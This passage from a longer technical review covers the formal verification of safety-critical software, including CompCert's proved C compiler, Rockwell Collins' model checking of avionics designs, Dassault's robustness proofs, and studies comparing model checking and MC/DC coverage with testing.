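*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) presented CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of its correctness. Researchers at the French institute Inria and elsewhere had been developing it for about five years. They wrote most of it in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant in which people construct a proof interactively and a small program checks every step.

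The theorem is about a program's observable behaviour. This includes the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. Write S ⇓ B if program S has behaviour B, and Comp(S) = OK(C) if the compiler accepts S and produces the code C. Then, for every S and C, and every B that does not go wrong,

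Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

If the compiler reports no error and the source program has a well-defined behaviour B, the compiled program also has behaviour B. Leroy assumes that both programs are deterministic, so each has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. B is therefore the compiled program's only behaviour, and any property of B that engineers have proved for the source also holds for the compiled code.

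A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people need. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a source program that goes wrong. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a function that creates an array with elements 0 and 1, then writes to element 2. The compiled code may overwrite unused memory and finish normally. It may overwrite the function's return address and jump somewhere unpredictable. Or the compiler may delete the write because nothing uses the array. All three results are consistent with the theorem, so the user needs separate evidence that the source has no such errors, which a sound analyser such as Astrée can provide.

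Another limitation matters for certification. Low-level requirements often concern a single function or symbol, whose result may never leave the program. Because that result is not an observable output, the compiler may optimise it away. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012), in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, describe a remedy, which is to insert an annotation such as this one:

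`__builtin_annot("x is %1", x);`

In the proof, the annotation counts as printing `x`, so CompCert must preserve the value of `x` at that point. The compiled program contains no instruction for the annotation, only a comment recording which register or memory location holds `x`. Airbus placed annotations around its symbols so that the theorem would cover the symbols' inputs and outputs. It also used annotations to pass variable ranges to the timing analyser.

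### Dividing the proof among the passes

By 2016, CompCert translated a program in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages, each a little closer to machine code. Leroy and colleagues gave the languages mathematically exact meanings and proved separately that each of 15 passes preserves the program's behaviour. Passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run in sequence, so the separate proofs combine into one for the whole chain.

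For each pass, the proof defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one. It then shows that if two states match and the original takes a step, the translated program can reach a matching state while performing the same inputs and outputs. So if the two programs start in matching states, their states continue to match for the whole run.

The difficult part is choosing the right definition of "match". Register allocation, the pass that assigns variables to registers, shows why. Consider this invented code:

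```c
a = x + 1;
b = a * 2;
return b + y;
```

The compiler can keep `y` in register 2 and use register 1 for `x`, then `a`, then `b`. Suppose `x` is 4 and `y` is 3. After the first line, `a` and register 1 are both 5, but `x` is still 4 in the original program. A proof that required every variable to equal its register would fail here, even though the program never reads `x` again. Leroy therefore requires a match only for variables whose current values the program may still use. After the first line those are `a` and `y`, and both match. After the second line they are `b` and `y`, and the result is 13 in both programs.

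Finding a good way to assign hundreds of variables to registers is hard, and the best-known methods are complicated to prove correct. But it is easy to check that an assignment never puts two variables in the same register while the program still needs both. CompCert therefore used an unproved routine to find the assignment and a proved checker to test it. If the routine had put `a` in register 2, `a` would have overwritten `y` while the program still needed `y`, and the checker would have stopped the compilation.

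### Checking each compilation instead

The checker is a small example of translation validation, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks its output after every run. A validator compares the source S with the code C, and it is correct if

Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ S ≈ C

where S ≈ C means that the compiled code preserves the source's behaviour. Leroy points out that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. Developers can then change the compiler without redoing a proof about its internals. If nobody has proved the validator, however, it may have bugs of its own.

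No validator can recognise every correct translation, because program equivalence is undecidable. Some correct compilations may therefore fail the check, and the project must change its code or find other evidence. A proved compiler avoids such failures in the passes its proof covers, but its developers must do more proof work in advance.

A validator also covers only the step it checks. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks C code that another tool generates for runtime monitors. It analyses the program that the compiler Clang produces from this code, so a bug in Clang could make the result wrong. Users must also ensure that their own compiler and settings do not change the program's meaning. The developers plan to look again at CompCert as a way to close this gap.

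### What the proof leaves out

CompCert's proof ends at assembly code. It doesn't cover the separate tools that preprocess the C source before compilation or those that assemble and link the output. To check assembly and linking, AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, developed Valex, which disassembles the finished program and compares its instructions with CompCert's output. Valex also checks that the addresses and the initial values of variables are correct.

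Some of the code inside CompCert is also unproved. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), a paper on adding optimisations to CompCert, lists as unproved parts of the front end and a late step that expands certain instructions, including those that reserve stack memory. The user must also trust Coq, the OCaml compiler, and the tool that translates the Coq program into OCaml. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) adds some of the techniques CompCert uses to call unproved routines.

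Problems can also arise when code compiled by CompCert is combined with code from another compiler. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a version of CompCert that AI coding agents ported to the proof assistant Lean in six weeks. In 22,062 tests against the original, 37 outputs differed. Two of these differences came from undefined behaviour. The other 35 occurred when a program passed data structures to functions compiled by GCC, which arranges them differently. These differences disappeared when one compiler handled both sides of the call.

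Leroy considered the definitions of C and assembly language the most delicate assumption. If CompCert's definition of C differs from the one a proof tool uses, the proof and the compilation may both be correct but apply to different programs. Experts can review the definitions, which are much shorter than the compiler. CompCert also includes an interpreter that runs C programs according to its definition, so testers can compare the results with what they expect.

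Csmith's results fit this account of the risks. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unproved front end. One made `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to false, though it is always true. The definition of PowerPC assembly also omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction, so CompCert generated numbers that were too large and the assembler rejected them. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

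Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the proved passes after about six years of processor time, although it found bugs in the corresponding parts of every other compiler tested. This is the best independent evidence that the proof made a difference, because the Utah researchers were trying to break the compiler. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which flight-control software uses heavily. CompCert's developers completed their formal treatment of floating-point numbers only in 2012, so the study gives no direct evidence about it.

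### Measurements on flight-control code

In 2011, Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a realistic flight-control prototype. They compared CompCert with Airbus's usual compiler at three settings, and used static analysis to calculate worst-case execution times. The table gives changes relative to the usual compiler with optimisation off.

| Compiler and setting | Code size | Memory reads through the cache | Worst-case time |
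|---|---|---|---|
| Usual compiler, optimised except for register allocation | +0.8% | +19.9% | −0.5% |
| CompCert | −25.7% | −76.4% | −12.0% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised | −38.2% | −81.8% | −18.4% |

Almost all the gain came from keeping values in registers. CompCert saved about two-thirds as much time as full optimisation, while still giving grounds for trusting the result.

The 2012 study used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program, and included the annotations. The average worst-case time per task fell by 10.6 percent and code size by 13.8 percent. The slowest modules improved by only 3.8 percent, mainly because they spent much of their time communicating with hardware. These are calculated limits for one processor and one style of generated code. Some of the researchers had also developed CompCert. Still, the comparison used Airbus's own baseline and showed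 where the usual compiler did better.

Outside aviation, the engine maker MTU found a larger gain in the control software for diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. When MTU replaced its unoptimised compiler with CompCert, the calculated processor load fell by about 28 percent (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, *CompCert*, 2018).

### The road to certification credit

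A faster program was of little use to Airbus unless the regulator accepted the compiler. Bedin França and colleagues warned in 2011 that qualifying CompCert would be arduous, because level A standards went far beyond normal practice in compiler development. They also considered using the proof to argue separately that each compilation was correct, without qualifying the whole compiler. In 2015 Leroy said nobody had ever tried to qualify a C compiler.

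The nuclear project set an earlier precedent, though under IEC 60880 rather than the aviation guidance. For evidence, MTU relied on a test suite for preprocessing, the proof for the main compilation, and Valex for assembling and linking. MTU also limited its programmers to a simple subset of C and used Astrée to look for undefined behaviour. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a safety system whose developers are similarly cautious and strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

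In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of ATR's 42 and 72 turboprops. According to AbsInt, this was the first time an applicant could claim certification credit for using a compiler on critical avionics software under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. The credit supports the objective of showing that properties proved of the source code also hold for the object code, even when the compiler optimises. Proofs about the source can then replace some of the tests that show the object code meets its low-level requirements and is robust against abnormal inputs. Integration tests are still needed, and another applicant would have to qualify CompCert for its own project.

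More than two decades passed between the start of the research and this credit, and proving the theorem took only part of that time. Leroy put the first version of the proof at 42,000 lines and three person-years of work, and by 2016 it had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years. The early compiler also lacked features that industrial users needed. According to the project's release history, CompCert gained 64-bit integers in 2013, a proved parser in 2014 and complete debugging information for PowerPC in 2015.

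The rules and the organisations around the compiler also had to change. Before 2011, when DO-333 let source-level proofs replace some object-code tests, a trusted compiler would have earned much less certification credit. In 2014 Inria licensed CompCert to AbsInt, a commercial supplier that could maintain it and prepare the qualification evidence. In 2018 AbsInt and Solid Sands, a company that makes compiler tests, began adding a test suite to CompCert's qualification kit. The compiler also had to go through qualification for a real avionics product, which finally happened with the ATR computer. The project's news page calls the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

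The six-week port to Lean suggests that the next proof of this kind could take much less time, although the agents had CompCert's design and proofs to work from. Writing proofs faster would not by itself shorten the work of documenting a compiler, testing its unproved parts and persuading a regulator to accept it.

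## Case reports from other manufacturers, and surveys of use

Airbus had close help from the researchers who built its tools, so its results may not carry over to other companies. Engineers elsewhere have tried formal methods on microprocessors, cockpit displays and business jets. The earliest of these projects began in the 1970s, when NASA wanted a flight computer for future aircraft that pilots could not fly by hand if the computer failed.

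### SIFT and its peer review

*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the Software Implemented Fault Tolerance computer, which the research institute SRI International designed for NASA. The designers used ordinary minicomputers and relied on software to handle their failures. SIFT had five to eight identical processors, each with its own clock and memory. At least three ran each task, and a majority vote determined the result. If a processor failed permanently, the software ignored it from then on.

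Voting works only if the healthy processors start from the same data. Suppose processor A reads a sensor and, because of a fault, sends the value 10 to B and 20 to C. When B and C exchange the values they received, B can't tell whether A sent two different values or C is misreporting. Adding a fourth processor, D, solves this. If A sends 10 to B, 20 to C and 10 to D, the other three exchange what they received and all take the majority value, 10. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, and it came out of the SIFT project.

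NASA's target was a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Since no feasible test could demonstrate this, NASA also paid SRI to develop ways of proving that such a computer worked correctly. SRI wrote a series of specifications. The top one stated what the whole system should do, and the bottom one gave preconditions and postconditions for Pascal procedures. SRI then used its own theorem prover, STP, to show that each specification implied the one above it. If the Pascal code met the bottom specification, and enough processors were working, the system would meet the top one.

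An SRI publication reported that the proof "has been completed all the way from the most abstract specification" to the Pascal program, except for the part about reconfiguring the system after a fault. In July 1983, NASA invited about 20 researchers, both advocates and sceptics of formal verification, to examine the work. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) records that the panel found SRI's claims "strongly misleading", mostly because of what SRI had left out.

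The proof did not cover timing or the probability of failure, although NASA's target was a probability. SRI had hoped to connect the proof to a statistical model of hardware failures, but gave this up. The proof also assumed that the Pascal compiler and the processors worked correctly. SRI made little progress on the parts written in assembly code. For the Pascal code, it worked on a cleaned-up version rather than the one running on the computer it had delivered to NASA. One panel member wrote that SRI had never carried out the code proof correctly.

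The specifications had problems too. The panel needed a day and a half to understand the top one, which SRI had meant to be simple enough for people to check by reading. Panel members also showed that three sets of axioms for basic mathematical ideas were either contradictory or didn't mean what SRI intended. A prover can derive anything from contradictory axioms, just as it can from the false hypotheses Cofer warned about. SRI found another gap in its proof while answering the panel's questions after the meeting.

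The work still improved the computer. During the verification, SRI reported finding four design faults that required changes to the implementation. Each would have prevented the system from tolerating a hardware fault under special circumstances. Even knowing the faults, SRI's researchers could not think of a test sequence likely to have exposed them. This is their own account, and nobody ran a test campaign for comparison, but it is plausible because a tester would have had to produce a particular hardware fault at a particular moment.

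The design also changed in ways that made programming harder. The 1978 version assigned tasks to processors while the system was running. In the later version, programmers had to prepare a schedule for every possible combination of working and failed processors, and fit every task into a fixed-length time slot. The panel suspected that SRI had made some of these changes to keep the proof manageable. The changes moved some of the complexity from the verified operating system to the unverified application programs, where a mistake could be just as dangerous.

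### What proof cost Rockwell Collins

The avionics maker Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, began its formal methods work with theorem proving. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes the company's work with SRI in 1993 and 1994 on the AAMP5, an avionics processor. The processor carries out each instruction as a sequence of smaller steps, called microcode, and the team wanted to prove that the microcode behaved as the programmer's manual specified.

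Let *m* be the complete internal state of the processor, and abs(*m*) the part a programmer can see. If microcode steps *i*₁ to *i*ₙ implement instruction *I*, the team had to prove

abs(*i*ₙ(…*i*₁(*m*))) = *I*(abs(*m*))

Suppose the instruction is "add", and the programmer sees 2 and 3 on top of the stack. On the right-hand side, 5 replaces them, as the manual specifies. On the left, the processor runs its internal steps, and the programmer then looks at the result. The proof shows that the two sides agree for every starting state.

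The engineers found two real errors while writing the specification, before proving anything, because the exact notation exposed ambiguities in the informal description. They had also planted two subtle errors in the microcode they gave SRI, and the proofs revealed both. The team completed proofs for 11 of the 209 instructions. Dividing the project's total hours by 11 gives 308 hours per instruction.

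The same partners then repeated the experiment on a simpler processor, the AAMP-FV, and proved 57 instructions at about 38 hours each. Some of the eightfold reduction in time came from the design, which had fewer instructions and was meant to be easy to verify. The team also reused definitions and proof strategies, and the processor's designers now knew enough to write the specifications themselves. The AAMP5 figure was somewhat inflated because it included the time spent specifying 108 instructions, most of which the team never proved. Miller's conclusion that a first project is a poor guide to the effort later ones will take seems right. But the 38-hour figure comes from an experiment on a favourable design that Rockwell Collins never manufactured.

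The company used proof on a processor it did sell, the AAMP7G, which can run programs of different criticality side by side. The proof showed that only programs permitted to interact with a given program could affect its data. In 2005 the processor received a security certificate that relied heavily on this proof. Engineers had written the mathematical model by hand, so they and a team from the US National Security Agency had to compare it with the microcode line by line.

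### Translating Simulink models for a model checker

In its next line of work, Rockwell Collins avoided writing the model by hand. Avionics engineers often design software as diagrams in Simulink, a commercial modelling tool, and generate code from them. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes software that the company developed with the University of Minnesota to translate the same diagrams for model checkers and theorem provers. The software rejects ambiguous diagrams. It converts the others into Lustre, a language with an exact mathematical meaning, and then into the checker's own language, in a dozen to more than 60 small steps.

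Some steps remove information that the checker doesn't need. They cut the time for one check from more than 29 hours to less than a second. Because translation was fast and automatic, engineers could also repeat a check whenever they changed the design.

The table shows three applications to real avionics designs. The reports by Miller and by Miller, Whalen and Cofer give the figures.

| System | What the software does | Size | Errors found by model checking |
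|---|---|---|---|
| FCS 5000 | Selects flight modes on business and regional jets | 36 modes, 488 transitions | 17 |
| ADGS-2100 window manager | Decides which information each cockpit display shows | 16,117 blocks | 98 |
| Effector blender for an unmanned aircraft | Calculates commands for six control surfaces | More than 2,000 blocks | 5 |

The window manager is the cockpit-display software that Cofer used to illustrate the evidence DO-333 requires. If a component fails, the software must choose the most important information and send it to a display that still works. Engineers divided the window manager into five parts, the largest of which had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. They checked 563 properties and found about one error for every six. The company's other accounts put the number of properties at 573 and 593.

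These were errors in early versions of the design, and later reviews and tests would have caught some of them. For the FCS 5000, the company's engineers judged that traditional methods could have missed 13 of the 17 errors and probably would have missed one more. Nobody published a similar judgement for the window manager. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012), the slides for a talk by Miller, adds that no errors had come to light in service. But the window manager also went through ordinary verification, so the clean record can't be credited to model checking alone.

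The most useful finding is that, by the end of the project, the window manager's developers were writing their own properties and checking them after every design change. Miller and colleagues say that a day's training and occasional help were usually enough. This applies to designs made mostly of true-or-false values and short lists of options, which the checker can handle without guidance.

The effector blender was much harder to check because it does a lot of floating-point arithmetic, which the checker could not handle. The team replaced the floating-point numbers with less precise fixed-point ones, so the analysis was no longer sound and was useful only for debugging. A reported error could be confirmed by trying it on the original design, but a successful check did not guarantee that the design was correct. The requirements also described the blender and the aircraft together, which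 was more than the tool could analyze. The team instead checked that the six commands always stayed within their calculated limits, and found five errors.

Checkers that can handle numbers often use induction, showing that a property holds at the start and that no step can break it. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step, and returns to 0 after 10. It can never be 7, but an inductive proof of "the counter is not 7" fails because the property allows the counter to be 5, and the next step would take it to 7. The counter can never be 5 either, and the proof succeeds if the engineer adds the property "the counter is even". Finding such properties takes skill, and researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA worked with Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa to automate this.

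### From an English requirement to a property

Miller and colleagues use a microwave oven to show how a requirement becomes a property. The requirement is that the door must always be closed while the oven is cooking. In the notation of the model checker NuSMV, this becomes

`AG(Cooking -> Door_Closed)`

The arrow means "implies", and `AG` means "in every state the system can reach". NuSMV took a few seconds to find a violation:

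| Step | Start button | Door | Mode | Steps of cooking left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not pressed | Open | Setup | 0 |
| 2 | Pressed | Closed | Cooking | 1 |
| 3 | Not pressed | Open | Cooking | 0 |

At step 3, two rules in the design applied at once, one to suspend cooking because the door was open and the other to continue the countdown. The designer had given the countdown priority, so the oven kept cooking. When Miller and colleagues swapped the priorities and ran the check again, the property held in every reachable state.

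Real requirements usually need more interpretation. One requirement for the window manager was to drive as many displays as possible with the graphics processors available. NuSMV found a violation in five seconds, but first an engineer had to decide what "as many as possible" meant. Suppose there are four displays and two graphics processors, each able to drive two displays. (These numbers are invented.) The requirement could become two properties:

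`AG((gp1_ok & gp2_ok) -> displays_on = 4)`

`AG((gp1_ok xor gp2_ok) -> displays_on = 2)`

Neither property covers the loss of both processors. The properties also require the number of displays to change in the same step in which a processor fails. If the real system needs a moment to switch over, the checker will report an error in a good design, and the engineer will have to state how long the switch may take, which the English sentence left open.

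In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. They translated by hand several hundred "shall" statements about a typical flight guidance system into properties, and eventually proved them all. They found many errors in both the model and the original requirements. The system was a realistic example rather than a product, but the result is a good argument for writing properties early, when mistakes in requirements are still easy to correct.

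Testers can measure structural coverage, but Miller and colleagues knew of no comparable way to tell whether a set of properties was sufficient. They found some errors by checking a few properties and others by checking more. Even a model that satisfies all 563 properties may violate a requirement that none of them covers.

Understanding a violation can also take time. Miller and colleagues report that most violations in their production models were no longer than a few steps. But *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) reports that ONERA's researchers, applying model checking to SCADE diagrams with Airbus, spent so much time interpreting violations that they built a tool to pick out the relevant parts. The number of steps is probably a poor measure of the effort needed to understand a violation, since each step may involve hundreds of signals.

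### Using a solver to write tests

The same tools can also produce tests. According to its slides, Rockwell Collins later used Kind, a model checker built on automatic logic solvers, for requirements-based testing.

The usual technique is to give the checker a claim that the engineer hopes is false. Suppose the engineer needs a test in which the autopilot is in landing mode and one of its sensors has just failed. The engineer asks the checker to prove that this never happens. If it can happen, the checker returns a sequence of inputs that leads to it, which the engineer can use as the test. If the checker proves the claim, no such test exists, which may explain a gap in the coverage figures. The technique is most useful when a situation arises only after a long series of events that a person would struggle to work out.

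The tool can also calculate the expected result from the model. Such a test can expose a mistake by a programmer, a code generator or a compiler, but if the model itself is wrong, the expected result will be wrong too.

### Robustness proofs on Dassault's Falcon jets

Dassault-Aviation used proof for a narrower purpose than Airbus, to show that abnormal inputs, such as readings from a broken sensor, could not push the flight-control software of its Falcon jets outside the conditions its designers had assumed. In the method Moy and Ledinot describe, Dassault generates the C code from diagrams and analyses it in units that average about 50,000 lines. Each diagram contains assertions, statements that must always be true, and there are a few hundred in all. Most give the range of values that a library function can accept.

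As an invented example, suppose a function that looks up values in a table accepts airspeeds from 0 to 500 knots. In normal flight the sensor reports between 0 and 450, but the analyst assumes that a broken sensor could report anything from −1,000 to 1,000. If the program limits the reading to 0–500 before it calls the function, a tool that tracks ranges can confirm that the assertion holds for every possible reading.

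Frama-C's abstract interpretation component proved about 85 percent of the assertions in this way, while also checking for runtime errors such as overflow. Dassault proved the rest deductively with Frama-C's WP component and automatic theorem provers. A specialist had to add a few assertions about the results of functions with heavy arithmetic, a task that required detailed knowledge of both the diagrams and the analysis.

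Dassault could not compare the cost with that of testing because it had never tested these properties. Its integration tests used pilots and real hardware to check how the aircraft responded to commands. Test cases to violate an internal assertion would have been expensive to design and their results inconclusive. Instead, engineers had followed design rules that kept the ranges simple, then argued by hand that no input could violate an assertion.

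The proof should therefore be compared with that manual analysis, which took about a person-month for every release of the software. Setting up the proof also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release. After that, the engineers who verified the diagrams could rerun the analysis themselves, saving roughly a person-month each time. Over five releases, Dassault would save about four person-months, or less if a major change to an algorithm required the specialist again.

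These are estimates from people who favoured the method, and Dassault described its use as experimental. The saving is also small compared with the cost of developing flight-control software. The stronger reason to adopt the method is that it replaced a human argument about ranges with a calculation that covers every input.

### NASA's worked examples for DO-333

None of these projects showed applicants how to present such evidence under DO-333. Cofer and Miller wrote a set of case studies for NASA in 2014 to fill that gap. The studies apply all three families of formal analysis to one example, a flight guidance system with two identical channels. The system compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with what the pilot has asked for, and calculates how the aircraft should pitch and roll. In most modes, one channel is active and the other copies its state so that it can take over.

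Cofer and Miller matched each method to a different part of the problem. They used theorem proving for the high-level requirements on how the two channels stay synchronised, because this involves messages between two computers over time and can be too complicated for an automatic search. They used model checking for the logic that selects flight modes within one channel, which consists mostly of true-or-false conditions. They used abstract interpretation for the source code of the control laws, where the danger is a runtime error in the arithmetic.

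For each part, the report lists the DO-178C objectives that the analysis could satisfy and the evidence an applicant would have to produce, which makes it more useful to a project manager than another count of errors. But Cofer and Miller did not attempt a complete certification, and no regulator had to decide whether the evidence was good enough for a real aircraft.

### What the surveys can show

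Case reports come from organisations that chose to try formal methods and then chose to publish. Surveys could correct for this, but most of their respondents already care about formal methods. NASA, for example, surveyed the people who came to its August 1992 workshop on formal methods, which engineers who had tried a theorem prover and given up had little reason to attend. The attendees included aerospace engineers and managers, officials from the FAA and defence agencies, professors, and NASA's own formal-methods contractors.

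Three later surveys have similar limits. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and colleagues published a survey of industrial projects that had used formal methods. Most respondents thought the methods had improved quality, but the sample included no projects that had used only tests, so it cannot show how common formal methods were. Many respondents also had no data on time or cost. In 2013 Jennifer Davis and colleagues reported that education, tools and the industrial environment were major barriers to adoption in American aerospace. The researchers included Cofer and Miller, who knew the industry well and had spent years promoting the methods. In 2020 Hubert Garavel and colleagues asked experts in formal methods what limited their use in industry. Many blamed engineers' lack of training. They may be right, but engineers who had rejected the methods might have put more blame on the tools.

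None of the three took a random sample of avionics projects, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of projects use formal methods. They are better evidence about why interested organisations struggle with these methods.

### How common the practice is

Miller argued that industry already used formal methods widely, but that people often failed to recognise them. Some went by other names, such as "model-based development", and companies had less reason than researchers to publicise their work. In the same period, Wiels and colleagues wrote that engineers still verified software mostly by simulation and testing.

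Both statements can be true because they rest on different standards for what counts as using formal methods. If drawing a control law in SCADE counts, the use of formal methods is common. Using a model checker to find design mistakes is less common, though probably more common than the published cases suggest, since a company can do it without telling a regulator or anyone else. Using a proof to replace required tests is much rarer. Airbus is the only aircraft maker in these reports that clearly did this routinely, and as late as 2017 Moy knew of no one who had acknowledged using DO-333 on a certification project.

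Lack of training is a smaller obstacle than the surveys suggest, at least for the simpler tools. Rockwell Collins trained engineers in model checking in a day, and Airbus gave its developers a 12-day course in its whole process. Both are short compared with a project that lasts for years. Training is a bigger obstacle for interactive theorem proving and numerical software, where the tools still needed specialists.

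The timing of the costs probably matters more. Rockwell Collins spent eight times as many hours per instruction on its first processor as on its second, and Dassault saved nothing on its first release. A manager responsible for one aircraft programme would pay for the tools, libraries and training, while later programmes would get most of the savings. Before DO-333, the manager also risked having a regulator reject the proof. The supplement reduced that risk, but it is still hard to start small because proofs and tests are difficult to mix within one component.

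The benefits are also hard to demonstrate to a manager who doubts them. *Software is infrastructure* notes that when engineers fix a bug, the failure it would have caused never happens, so there is little to measure. Its writers, who have taught the subject for nearly a decade, add that most of their students do not see why a mathematical approach is worth the effort. Rockwell Collins persuaded its engineers by finding mistakes in their designs within minutes of a change. A proof that finds no mistakes may do more for the safety of the aircraft, but it is much less persuasive to the people who pay for it.

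## Studies that compare methods or test them under attack

Model checking found 98 errors in Rockwell Collins' window manager, but we can't tell from that number how many of them ordinary tests would have caught. To find out, someone has to apply both methods to the same software, preferably with separate teams. Researchers have published a few such comparisons, and in one programme they also gave the finished software to professional attackers.

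### Two teams and one flight-control component

The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded a comparison of testing and model checking in the CerTA FCS (Certification Technologies for Advanced Flight Critical Systems) programme. Lockheed Martin engineers tested part of the flight software for an unmanned aircraft, while a Rockwell Collins team checked the same part with NuSMV. Both teams worked from the same requirements. According to Miller, they communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer, so that neither would influence the other.

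Rockwell Collins and the testers examined software that manages redundant sensors. It compares three readings of the same quantity, rejects a sensor that has failed, and combines the remaining readings. The design has only 169 blocks, but the aircraft uses a copy of it for each of its ten control surfaces. Rockwell Collins wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the testers spent about 50% more time and found none.

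One of the errors broke a requirement that a single brief disagreement must not cause the program to declare a sensor failed. Whalen, Cofer and colleagues (2008), in *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process*, express this for sensor B as

`AG(!b_miscompare -> AX(failure_report != b_failed))`

`AX` means "in every possible next state". If B agrees with the other sensors in this cycle, the program must not report B as failed in the next cycle, because B can have disagreed at most once by then.

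The design broke this rule because it had a single counter for consecutive disagreements, shared by all the sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is five. If A disagrees for four cycles and recovers just as B starts to disagree, the counter reaches five and the program declares B failed after only one cycle. The engineers corrected this by giving each sensor its own counter. Tests that disturbed one sensor at a time would never have exposed the error.

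The score of 12 to 0 exaggerates the difference between the methods. Storm (2009), writing for Lockheed Martin in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems in a Model-Based Development*, explains that the testers did not run a comprehensive test programme. The table gives the company's classification of the errors, in which only severities 1 and 2 affect the safety of flight.

| Classification | Errors | Likely to be found by a comprehensive test programme |
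|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Severity 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Led to a change in the requirements | 2 | Not stated |
| Requirement not yet implemented | 3 | Not stated |
| Redundant | 1 | Not stated |

Full testing would therefore probably have found three of the six errors that had a severity grade. The other three involved intermittent faults or several faults at nearly the same time, which Storm considered infeasible to test on the complete system.

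Storm attributes 60 percent of the combined effort to testing and 40 percent to model checking, counting only work that a team would repeat on each project. Whalen and colleagues put that recurring work at about 130 hours for model checking, which implies about 195 hours for testing. But the model-checking team spent nearly 400 hours in all, about twice the testing figure, mostly on extending its translation tools to handle Lockheed Martin's diagrams. The 195 hours, however, leave out the testers' work on improving their own equipment. The model-checking hours also include correcting the errors found, while the testing hours cover only the testers' own test cases.

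Once the tools existed, repeating the analysis took little time. Lockheed Martin later supplied a modified design with ten more requirements. The Rockwell Collins team took about eight hours to adapt the model, check it and trace six failed properties to one new logic error.

CerTA FCS is good evidence that model checking can find errors that limited testing misses, at a similar recurring cost. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because only one team used each method and Rockwell Collins, which had built the model-checking tools, looked for a component that suited them. The effector blender, which its team checked in a later phase of the programme, would have suited the tools much less.

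### Whether MC/DC finds errors that other tests miss

DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, 74 percent of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) examined whether the extra tests found anything important.

The testers used the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software, roughly 6,000 lines of C, stops the satellite from tumbling after launch and then keeps it pointing in the right direction. They first ran functional tests derived from the specification. These tests found several errors, including a threshold of 1.7453 that should have been 0.0017453. They then measured MC/DC coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps in it. This second stage took about 40 percent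 of the total testing time.

Most of the code that the functional tests had missed dealt with faults. For instance, the satellite carries two magnetometers, but neither had failed in the simulations, so the code for switching between them had not fully run. Most of the new tests passed, but one selected an invalid magnetometer and crashed the program because the code meant to handle that error used an uninitialized pointer.

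Another error involved the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the program stored 0 when the paddles were stowed and 1 when they were deployed. The programmers later switched to four bits, one for each paddle, so "all deployed" became 1111 in binary, or 15. Several places in the code still used the old notation, including a line that compared the value with 1, so after deployment the program kept using the stowed satellite's inertia (its resistance to turning). The two sets of inertia values were so similar that nobody noticed the difference in the simulations. Coverage analysis exposed the error because the comparison was never true. It also revealed that a mistake with the same variable kept the program from ever making one of its switches between operating modes.

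These examples support measuring coverage, but not necessarily MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson say in their abstract that MC/DC found errors that a weaker measure could not have found. In the body of the paper they identify one such error, and say that "it would not have caused any damage had it remained undetected". Decision coverage could also have revealed the paddle error. They reply that this was luck, since finding the same mistake in a decision with "and" instead of "or" would have required MC/DC. That is a reasonable argument about what MC/DC could find, but the study gives little evidence of how often MC/DC finds serious errors.

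The order of the tests is another limitation. Nobody spent the same additional time on more functional tests, which might have found some of the same errors. For example, simulating a broken magnetometer would have revealed the crash without a coverage tool.

MC/DC cost little more than decision coverage on HETE-2 because only 11 percent of the decisions combined several conditions. For a decision with one condition, the two measures are identical. A programmer can exploit this by breaking up a complicated decision. The spoiler logic from the earlier example could become

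```c
if (left) {
    if (right) return true;
}
return speed > 70;
```

The function does the same thing as before, but full MC/DC now takes three tests instead of four. They could be both legs compressed, only the left leg compressed at 100 knots, and neither leg compressed at 50 knots. None has only one leg compressed at low speed, when the spoilers must stay shut, so the tests are weaker even though coverage is still 100 percent. Dupuy and Leveson add that such nested logic is itself prone to errors.

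### Anomalies in software that had already passed

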